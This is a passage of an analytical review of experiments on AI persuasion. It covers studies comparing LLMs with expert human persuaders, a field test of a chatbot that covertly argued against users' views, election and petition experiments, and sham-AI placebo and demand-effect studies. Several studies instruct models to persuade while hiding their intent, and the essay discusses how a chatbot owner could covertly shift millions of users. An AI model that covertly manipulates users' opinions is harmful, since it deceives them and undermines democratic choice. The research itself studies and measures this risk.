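When experiments disagree, researchers usually pool their effect sizes in a meta-analysis. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched for experiments up to May 2025 that compared AI and human persuaders directly. They found seven usable studies, including the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz, with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes in total. Nearly half of the participants came from one paper, which tested political persuasion by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

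The average effect was *g* = 0.02 in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But *I*² was 76%, so most of the variation between estimates came from real differences in the effect rather than sampling error. A τ of roughly 0.11, calculated from the published numbers, would put 95% of true effects between about −0.19 and 0.23. So although the average is near zero, people would be modestly more persuasive than AI in some settings and modestly less persuasive in others.

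Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format (one written message or a live conversation) or the topic explained the variation. None was significant when tested separately. In a joint analysis, each was significant, and together they explained about 82% of the variance between studies.

It is tempting to conclude that these factors determine whether AI wins. The trouble is which combinations researchers had tested:

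| Model | One written message | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 estimates (health, politics, propaganda) | None |
| GPT-4 | 2 estimates (health) | 2 estimates (politics) |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | None | 3 estimates (politics, quiz) |

All the estimates for the oldest models come from single messages, and all those for the newest come from conversations. If the newest models had done better, either the model or the format could have been the reason. Only GPT-4 has estimates in both formats, but its two single-message estimates concern health and its two conversation estimates concern politics, so the effect of format can't be separated from the effect of topic.

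A statistical model can still produce separate numbers for the three factors by assuming that each adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the other two. With topic included, however, the 12 estimates fall into only seven distinct combinations. Because the joint analysis has six adjustable numbers to fit them, it would explain much of the variance between studies almost regardless of what caused it. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their analysis may overfit, meaning that it may describe chance features of these 12 estimates rather than a pattern that would recur.

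Strangely, its estimates make the old GPT-3 family more persuasive than GPT-4, by 0.22. As a result, the largest predicted advantage for AI, *g* = 0.66, is for GPT-3 models in live conversations about health, although none of the seven studies tested those models in live conversation. The comparison between the two families depends entirely on health messages, the only combination of format and topic in which both were tested. The GPT-3 estimates there come from a paper on vaccination messages, which measured how effective readers thought a message was. The GPT-4 estimates come from a paper on storytelling, which measured support for policies and people's intentions. The gap between the families could easily be due to differences between the two papers.

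The published coefficients from the joint analysis also don't match the quiz result. For a live conversation with Claude on a topic other than health or politics, they give −0.07, a slight advantage for humans. The quiz supplies the only estimate for that combination, and in it Claude beat the humans by about 0.38. A fitted value doesn't have to match the data exactly, but a gap this large is worth checking against the public dataset before anyone relies on the joint analysis.

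In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the meta-analysis to explain why frontier models now outperform people in live conversation. These models may well do better, but these 12 estimates can't show it. In the joint analysis, the newer Claude models do worse than GPT-4, which does worse than GPT-3. Separating the explanations would take an experiment that randomly assigns people to old and new models, in both formats and on the same topics.

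### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far, with 18,978 text conversations in four preregistered experiments. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, ranging from GPT-4o to newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and were instructed to rely on information.

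The human persuaders were much stronger than those in earlier studies. Some had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a fundraising company and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

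| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

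For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by one point, which was not significant.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the AI's lead was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). This null result is much more informative than the one from Telegram, because the interval rules out even half of the original 4.1-point lead.

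So the AI made more arguments than an expert did, but word for word they were no better. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This evidence is correlational, and the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of facts. They do count against Liu and colleagues' earlier suggestion that Claude won the quiz partly by using words of total certainty, such as "completely". In the new experiments the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead.

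The fourth experiment measured behaviour, which the conspiracy study had tried and failed to do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the two effects (11.3 to 18.1) is more certain.

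Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The researchers detected no difference between AI and canvassers in a new donation decision. They had not preregistered this follow-up, although they used the preregistered analysis.

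The preprint's claims narrowed in revision. Its title in June, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, mentions neither text nor the particular experts. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quoted the closing passage of that version, which put AI above "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The later version limits the conclusion to "text-based conversation" and "the expert humans we tested". The experiments support only the narrower claim. In them, strangers typed to each other without seeing or hearing one another. Copying and pasting was disabled, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied, which may have slowed them down. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the laboratory result but doubts that it holds in everyday use.

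### Wrong or out of date

The early studies that found no AI advantage may have been wrong, or they may have been right about GPT-4 and its predecessors, which newer models have since surpassed.

These conclusions were stated with more certainty than the evidence supported, but the case that they are wrong is weak. Multiplying the logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π, a standard conversion, puts the GPT-4 debates on the same scale as the quiz. GPT-4's advantage is then about *d* = 0.33 with personal data and 0.11 without, compared with 0.38 for Claude in the quiz. The difference between 0.11 and 0.38 gives a *z* of about 2.1, just past the usual threshold for significance. If true effects also vary between settings with a τ of 0.11, as in the meta-analysis, *z* falls to about 1.4. The conversion is rough and the tasks were very different, but a tie in one study and a win in the other don't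 contradict each other.

The idea that newer models have overtaken people is more plausible, and the restricted AI offers some support for it. When limited to about 50 words a message, it matched the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points, while ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7. Recent models therefore seem to be about twice as persuasive as ordinary workers even when they write briefly, whereas GPT-4, also writing briefly and without personal data, had no clear lead over such workers. Improved models would explain this difference, but the results come from different experiments, and the AI's instructions also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues used a strategy that earlier research had found most effective, while Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a much simpler prompt.

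Message length complicates both readings. The AI did best where it wrote far more than the people it was compared with. Where researchers kept it brief, it had no clear lead, except when GPT-4 was given personal data. Some of the apparent progress since 2024 may come from researchers letting the models write more. The older models had tighter length limits, so it is not possible to tell from the published studies how much of the change is due to newer models and how much to longer messages.

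A direct test would put gpt-4-0613 and a current model into the same debates against new human opponents, with short messages for some participants and messages of any length for others. Salvi and colleagues proposed repeating their experiment as new models appeared, but a team would also have to rerun the old model to learn whether the models have improved.

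## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot

Most experiments on AI persuasion are survey experiments, in which a questionnaire assigns people to read or discuss something and then asks for their opinions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that this research mostly depends on "enforced exposure". Participants have agreed to talk, and the researchers are paying for their attention. Someone who opens a chatbot at home to plan a holiday has made no such agreement and may never mention politics.

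*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) came closer to those conditions with a preregistered field experiment, conducted during people's ordinary activity. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

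Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions followed a bell curve and everyone moved by the same amount, a shift of 0.36 would take at most 14% of people from one side to the other. The 21 points is higher than that, so either many participants were close to the dividing line or some moved a long way while others stayed put. The result may therefore be particular to this policy.

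If the three groups were about equal in size, the standard error of each shift was roughly 0.044, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers. The covert effect could then be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.12. That range includes zero, and even its upper end is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

### Why this is not a failed replication

If Kalla had compared only the covert chatbot with the unmodified one, the tiny effect might have meant that the survey experiments' findings on AI persuasion were wrong. It might also have meant that no argument could change people's views on this policy, that the questions were too crude to detect a change, or that people stop listening to a chatbot after two months.

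The open conversation makes all of these explanations unlikely, because people from the same pool, after the same eight weeks, changed their answers about the same policy. The third group was in effect a successful conceptual replication of the survey experiments. Chance is not a good explanation for the gap either, since the two effects are about seven standard errors apart. The survey result held for arranged conversations but did not generalise to arguments that a chatbot slips into everyday use.

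### Possible causes of the gap

The open conversation differed from the covert persuasion in that the policy was certain to come up, participants were there to discuss it, the chatbot could argue directly, and anyone could guess which answer it was promoting. The third group got all of these together, so the three averages cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap between 0.36 and 0.034.

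Take how often the topic arose. The average effect on everyone with the covert chatbot is the share of people who ever raised the policy, *p*, multiplied by the average effect on those people, *e*:

$$0.034 = p \times e$$

If 10% of participants raised it, the chatbot moved them by 0.34, almost as much as the open conversation did, but if everyone raised it, the chatbot moved them by only 0.034. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell a very persuasive chatbot with few opportunities from a weak one with many.

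Conversation records can separate these two cases if people who discussed economic policy with the covert chatbot are compared with people who discussed it with the unmodified one. Comparing them with everyone else would be misleading, because people who discuss economic policy with a chatbot are unusual. The covert chatbot should have behaved like the unmodified one until the topic came up, so the same kinds of people should have raised it in both groups. The comparison would therefore keep the benefit of random assignment and estimate *e* directly. It would be less precise, however, because at 10% each group would have only about 105 such people, and the standard error would rise to 0.14.

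The effect of attention is harder to isolate because no two of the three groups differ only in attention. A person who mentions a tax while asking for help with an essay wants the essay finished, and may skim past an argument that a paid participant would read.

An experiment on shopping gives better evidence about directness. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that promoted sponsored products. With no restriction on how the model persuaded, about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, the figure fell to 40.7%, presumably because the model argued less forcefully. When they instead labelled the products as sponsored and warned participants in advance, it was 55.5%, which was not a significant drop from 61%. If political arguments work similarly, part of Kalla's gap comes from the covert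 chatbot arguing less forcefully.

Openness probably doesn't explain the gap. In *Just the facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how far their conspiracy beliefs fell (an estimated 1.8 points less persuasion, with an interval from 6.1 less to 2.5 more). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with 1,500 participants, found that disclosing persuasive intent made a chatbot less persuasive. The two results differ on whether disclosure matters, but if it does reduce persuasion, the covert chatbot should have had an advantage.

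Demand effects would work the other way, because people who don't notice any persuasion can't guess which answer it is meant to produce. Some of the 0.36 may therefore be compliance. To explain the whole gap, though, compliance would have to account for nine-tenths of the open effect. That seems too much, because in *Dialogues on Democracy* the AI's arguments changed more minds than simply telling participants that their claim was wrong. Researchers can estimate demand effects by deliberately varying what participants expect, but Kalla didn't do this with the three groups.

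Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came at the end, while some of the covert arguments had up to eight weeks to wear off. If the 0.36 effect fades as much as the AI's effect did in the comparison with elite debaters and canvassers, a survey some months later would show a smaller gap between the two kinds of persuasion, because the larger effect would shrink by more.

### Voters in three countries

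The effect of open conversations also varies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections. They recruited 2,306 people in the United States in 2024, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* In 2025, they recruited more than 1,500 people in Canada during the last week of the campaign and more than 2,100 in Poland during the last two weeks, Science in Poland reports. Participants said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

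| Election | Candidate | Gain in stated votes (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Each gain compares people whose chatbot supported the candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival, so it combines the effects of persuasion toward each candidate. The effect of one conversation is smaller. In the American experiment, among people who talked to a chatbot that supported Harris, the share choosing her rose by 2.1 points during the conversation.

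The Canadian gains are clearly larger than the American ones by the test for comparing two estimates, with a *z* of 2.9 between the Harris and Carney figures and 4.5 between the Trump and Poilievre figures. The Canadian and Polish gains are too imprecise to tell apart. Lin and colleagues ran the American analysis of vote choice after seeing the data, but the results are similar on their main measure, a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates. Science in Poland reports that the Canadian effect on that scale was nearly three times the American one.

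The candidates, the date and parts of the design differed along with the country, so the results don't show that Canadians are three times as persuadable. A referee for *Nature*, which published the experiments, observed that American presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump inspires especially firm opinions. Voters who have heard about a candidate for years have less to learn from a chatbot, which could plausibly explain the difference, but testing this would require comparing little-known and famous candidates in the same country at the same time.

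The importance of facts also varied. Forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence cut its effect on candidate preference in Canada by more than half. The reduction in its effect on vote choice was significant for Poilievre but not for Carney, and in Poland it was not significant for either candidate.

The experiments also measured how likely people were to vote at all. In the United States, supporters of both candidates became about two points more likely to vote after talking to a chatbot on their own side, compared with one on the other side. In Canada neither side showed a significant increase, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters did. The Canadian result does not show that the effect was absent there, because the estimate for Carney's supporters, 0.5 points with an interval from −1.8 to 2.7, is compatible with the American figure. Many supporters had also put their chance of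 voting at 100% before they started, so it could not increase.

Participants in all three countries took part in arranged conversations and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that this leaves the effect in real politics unclear. Another referee raised the same problem in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the American part of the research as first submitted. The referee warned that distraction, cynicism or reluctance might weaken persuasion in an actual campaign, and objected that the researchers had measured no real behaviour. About a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, but it was measured through survey answers.

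### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour directly. In two preregistered experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. Each was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, the voting system or the treatment of mother pigs. Most then chatted for about seven minutes with a current AI model instructed to get them to sign, while a control group chatted about topics such as recycling. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

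The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also gave more real money, as they did when AI competed with professional fundraisers, but the increase here was only about 8 pence. An effort task gave weaker evidence. People could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times on average. The difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

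The models in the petition study had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, yet they persuaded many people to sign. Concealment alone evidently doesn't prevent a large effect when the whole conversation is about the cause. This makes infrequent or inattentive exposure a more likely reason for Kalla's small covert effect, although signing a petition is a different outcome from changing one's mind about a policy.

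In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was significant, and the researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

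Each data point in these correlations is a version of the AI, not a person, so the correlations can't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. There are also very few data points. The standard 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so even a strong relationship in the second experiment could have gone undetected. The strategies' effects on signing also varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship with attitudes harder to detect.

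The more convincing evidence comes from instructing the model to supply facts about the issue. This strategy was among the best at changing attitudes in both experiments. In the first, it increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but brought in about as many signatures. In the second, it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, so a researcher who had measured only attitudes would have recommended the wrong prompt to a petition organiser.

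In exploratory analyses, attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI gave the first group reasons to support the petition and prompted the second group to sign it. If that is right, attitude change is a poor predictor of action partly because the people who act already hold favorable attitudes, which have little room to change.

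### What survey experiments can predict

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that attention is much harder to obtain than persuasion. Tadepalli calls the experimental setting "easy-mode persuasion" and cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections, in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the campaign's AI text messages. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by 21 points, as in Kalla's open conversation, the average shift across all targeted voters would be under 0.4 points.

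Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is less useful. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, and polls in key races then underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But this evidence concerns advertisements rather than conversations with an AI, and there was no control group to show how people would have voted without the advertising.

The reply is that a survey experiment measures what a persuader could do if people engaged. Read that way, 0.36 is an overstatement only when someone treats it as a forecast for people who never had the conversation. Many researchers who run these experiments accept this condition. Hackenburg and colleagues say that engagement may be the main bottleneck, and Rand, a senior author of the voter experiments, calls engagement a high bar to clear, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*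 (2026).

The disagreement is about how often people will engage, which depends on who is trying to persuade them. A campaign has to win attention from strangers, so most of the people it loses never reach the first argument. The method can still be worth using. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

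The owner of a popular chatbot is in a different position because people already use it every day. Kalla's experiment is the closest test of this, and its result is only partly reassuring. If the estimated shift of one percentage point is real, the same shift across millions of users would be enough to decide a close referendum. The chatbot in the experiment also waited for its topic to come up. An owner could have the chatbot raise the subject, though users might notice and leave.

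The chatbot also argued only against what people already believed. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause, so a chatbot that covertly urged users to act on their existing views might have a large effect on their behaviour while barely changing their attitudes.

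## Effects of believing that an AI is helping

In sham-AI experiments, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. This separates the effect of the belief from the effect of the software. Most studies combine the two, so a replication that describes the same system differently to participants could produce a different result.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments, both run online. In the first, participants had 45 seconds to unscramble each of 20 words. The researchers told one group that nothing would adjust the difficulty, a second that the puzzles would get easier after errors and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would read their pulse and emotions through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit their stress level. All three groups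 got the same puzzles in random order.

Before starting, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would do better than the other groups. The analysis covers the 255 people who understood the instructions and made a reasonable effort. Those with the error-based assistant had higher expectations than the control group (*p* = .001) and rated their performance higher afterwards (*p* = .022). The webcam AI did not significantly raise either rating (*p* = .086 and .673), although the paper's introduction says that both assistants raised expectations.

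In the second experiment, new participants solved 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly switched on and 40 without it. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, and rated their performance with it higher before and after the puzzles. Kosch and colleagues changed to this design partly so that participants could compare the two versions, but trying both also makes it easier to guess what the researchers are interested in.

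Believing that an AI was helping did not change the average number of puzzles people solved in either experiment. In the second, people who expected more from the AI tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. A simpler explanation is that people who improve with practice may both expect and achieve more in whichever condition comes second, which for half the participants was the AI condition.

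### Pleasing the researcher or really doing better

The higher ratings could be sincere or a demand effect. Some participants who guess what a study is about want to please the researchers, out of kindness or to help science. Others deliberately do the opposite. People may also want to look consistent, so someone who rated a policy at 70 before a conversation may stay near 70 afterwards. Trying to please the researchers usually exaggerates an effect, while defying them or trying to look consistent tends to hide it.

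In a placebo effect, believing that an AI is helping changes how well a person performs. Someone who thinks an AI is choosing suitable puzzles might panic less and solve more of them, and would get the same benefit at home for as long as the belief lasted. Participants who give an answer just to please a researcher get no such benefit.

Kosch and colleagues use "placebo effect" broadly enough to include a belief in improvement that persists after using the system. They found no placebo effect in the narrower sense of a change in performance. Participants' ratings alone can't show whether they felt more capable or were being polite.

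### A small gain in speed

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, presented at the CHI conference in 2024, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) reported a change in performance. Their preregistered laboratory experiment had 64 people in the analysis. A letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times while an AI supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers, and 200 times with the AI supposedly off. The pace was random throughout.

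Participants responded about 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI on, and were right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.4% with it off. According to a model of decision-making, the gain came from people taking in information faster. For comparison, practice made them 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

The evidence for this gain is weaker than it looks. Kloft and colleagues' analysis of speed pooled about 22,500 separate responses. It allowed people to differ in their overall speed, but not in how much the sham AI affected them. This makes the average effect look more certain than it is if some people sped up and others slowed down. The paper also gives the effect as *d* = 0.12, here the average gain divided by the spread of individual gains. With the 58 people whose performance data the researchers kept, the usual test statistic is

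$$t = 0.12 \times \sqrt{58} \approx 0.9$$

which is well short of the 2 or so needed for significance. (The decision-making model implies a much larger *d* of 0.74, but that comes from the model's predictions, which smooth out much of the variation between people.) The gain also did not depend on whether participants said they had believed in the AI, as a placebo effect should. They answered that question after learning the truth, however, so some may have exaggerated their doubts.

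The finding about expectations is stronger, and it is harder to explain as participants simply doing what the researchers seemed to want. Kloft and colleagues told half the participants that the AI was unreliable and made people perform worse, yet this group also expected to do better with it. These participants may still have assumed that researchers who test an AI hope it will work.

Some participants may also have missed the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description. Those who did not have to pass a comprehension test before continuing expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI on. Those who did expected about 3 more, which was indistinguishable from zero, though they were still optimistic about their speed. Kloft and colleagues call this a replication, but it repeated only the questions about expectations and not the letter task, so it provides no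 new evidence about performance.

Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), an independent team, tested performance again with a different task in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*. In their study, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse, once as it was, once with supposed "predictive AI" and once with a fake sensor that appeared to read their pulse. Expectations rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale to about 5.6 with either sham system. Performance, workload and usability ratings did not improve significantly, although some students described the predictive mouse as "smoother" and "faster" in interviews.

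| Experiment | People in the performance analysis | Expected to do better with the sham AI? | Performance with the sham AI | Performance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 | Only with the error-based assistant | 71.1% solved (error-based), 67.6% (webcam) | 70.6% solved |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 | Yes | 61.2% solved | 60.8% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | 58 | Yes | 604 milliseconds | 611 milliseconds |
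| von Felten and colleagues | 28 | Yes | 5.57 units (predictive), 5.60 (sensor) | 5.54 units |

The units in the last row are bits per second, which combine speed and accuracy. These studies are conceptual replications of one another. The rise in expectations has replicated across tasks and research teams, except with the webcam AI in the first experiment. Performance has improved only once, by about 1%. The mouse study doesn't rule out a gain that small, because its published statistics imply a margin of error of plus or minus 2 to 3%. A much larger placebo effect looks unlikely, at least on simple tasks.

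### Why AI studies are exposed to demand

Researchers usually tell participants that they are using an AI, and participants arrive with opinions about what AI can do. Persuasion experiments also tend to ask for the same opinion immediately before and after a conversation about it, which makes the purpose easy to guess. An influential 2021 study found that asking twice did little to distort survey results, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion rests on six experiments with convenience samples. These findings also don't establish whether asking twice distorts results when a chatbot argues for one answer between the two questions.

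Control groups are another weakness, because someone who gets a new AI tool can expect more from it than someone who gets a search engine or nothing. Medical trials deal with this by giving the control group an inert pill that looks like the drug. In 2022, Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library and found only four studies that used an equivalent control. Welsch, a co-author of both early sham-AI papers, concludes in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems. The sham experiments support this for questionnaires about how well a system works, but much less for measured performance.

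Even when the control group uses the same tool, the groups can still differ in demand effects, the tendency of participants to give the answers they think the researchers want. In the conspiracy experiments, both groups used the same chatbot, but it argued for a particular answer in only one group.

### Putting limits on a demand effect

Randomisation does not remove this problem, because the treatment itself can reveal the purpose. If *D* is the amount by which demand shifts a group's average answer, then

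$$\text{observed effect} = \text{true effect} + D_{\text{AI}} - D_{\text{control}}$$

Experimenter demand does not bias the comparison between two groups if it shifts their answers equally, but researchers cannot observe these shifts. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) therefore add demand deliberately, telling some participants that the researchers expect a high answer and others that they expect a low one. If these hints are at least as strong as the clues already in the study, the average answer without demand lies between the averages under the two hints.

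This table shows how it would work for a chatbot that argues for a policy. The numbers are invented averages on a scale of support from 0 to 100.

| Group | Told that low support is expected | No hint | Told that high support is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the AI about the policy | 56 | 60 | 62 |
| Talked to the AI about pets | 49 | 50 | 52 |

Without hints, the effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The smallest true effect compatible with the table is the lowest plausible average for the people who discussed the policy minus the highest for the control group, which is 56 − 52 = 4 points. The largest is 62 − 49 = 13 points. Demand might therefore account for up to 6 of the 10 points. A real study would have to widen the range of 4 to 13 points to allow for sampling error.

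The range of possible effects depends heavily on the choice of hint. If a much stronger hint moved the policy group's average between 48 and 70 and the control group's between 42 and 58, the true effect could be anywhere from −10 to 28. That would show only that people can respond strongly when a researcher pushes them, not that the original effect came from demand.

de Quidt and colleagues tried both kinds of hint in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using standard tasks from economics such as sharing money with a stranger. The weak version told participants "We expect" them to give, work or invest more (or less) than they normally would. On average, the gap between the high and low groups was 0.13 standard deviations. The strong version told participants that they would "do us a favor" by doing so, and the gap was 0.6. In a test of whether pay makes people work harder,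 the effect survived even the strong hints.

If AI conversations produced the same gaps in both the treatment and control groups, demand could inflate an effect by at most 0.26 with the weak hints and 1.2 with the strong ones. The effect of 0.36 that Kalla found for an open conversation is above the first limit but below the second. These limits are only a rough guide, because changing a stated opinion is easier than giving away money.

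The method also makes assumptions that may not hold in AI conversations. It assumes that participants, on average, follow the hint rather than defy it, that the hint doesn't change what they really think, and that it is stronger than the study's own clues. One sentence from a researcher may be a weaker clue than eight minutes of argument from a chatbot, in which case the true answer could lie outside the range. A strong hint would be safer but would make the range much wider.

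De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in a later overview, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. For studies of AI persuasion, that would mean asking the final question in a separate survey or measuring behaviour that requires participants to give something up.

### Little demand in online surveys

The most direct evidence that demand effects are a minor problem comes from political science. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published experiments, using more than 12,000 participants. One experiment tested whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. The researchers told randomly chosen participants what result they expected, and in some cases told different groups that they expected opposite results.

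This made no detectable difference to the experiments' results. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants an extra 25 cents for answering as the hypothesis predicted. A few results shifted, but across all the experiments there was still no detectable change.

One objection to this finding is that participants weren't paying attention. The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses the finding alongside the researcher Sood's argument that online survey answers are very noisy. Mummolo and Peterson's checks give the objection some support. In their first two surveys, telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 10 to 22 percentage points. If 15 more people in 100 take in the hypothesis, the average answer can move by only 15% of the
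change in those people's answers. The demand effect among people who understood the purpose could therefore be several times larger than the average effect.

It is doubtful that the result carries over to long conversations with an AI. Mummolo and Peterson give several reasons why survey participants rarely help the researchers: they see only one version of the material, it is buried among other questions, nobody is there to give them cues, and many are inattentive. A participant who debates a chatbot has to read and reply, and can hardly miss the subject. The chatbot also responds much as a person would, which may bring back some of the social pressure of a laboratory. But it is also easier to genuinely change the minds of attentive people, so a larger effect in a long chat is not in itself evidence that participants are helping the researchers.

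Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report two preregistered experiments on AI conversations, with 3,208 American participants. They warned some participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the AI would take. If people mainly wanted to give the answer the study seemed to favour, knowing the AI's side should have made them agree with it more, but they changed their minds about as little as those who got only the general warning.

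That doesn't settle the question, because the warning also gave people a good reason to discount the AI's arguments. It may also have created a demand effect in the other direction, since someone who has just read that chatbots can manipulate people could reasonably guess that the researchers hope to see resistance. Orchinik and Rand were testing a protection against persuasion. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to hint at the expected answer without implying anything about whether the AI is trustworthy.

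### The same AI with a different label

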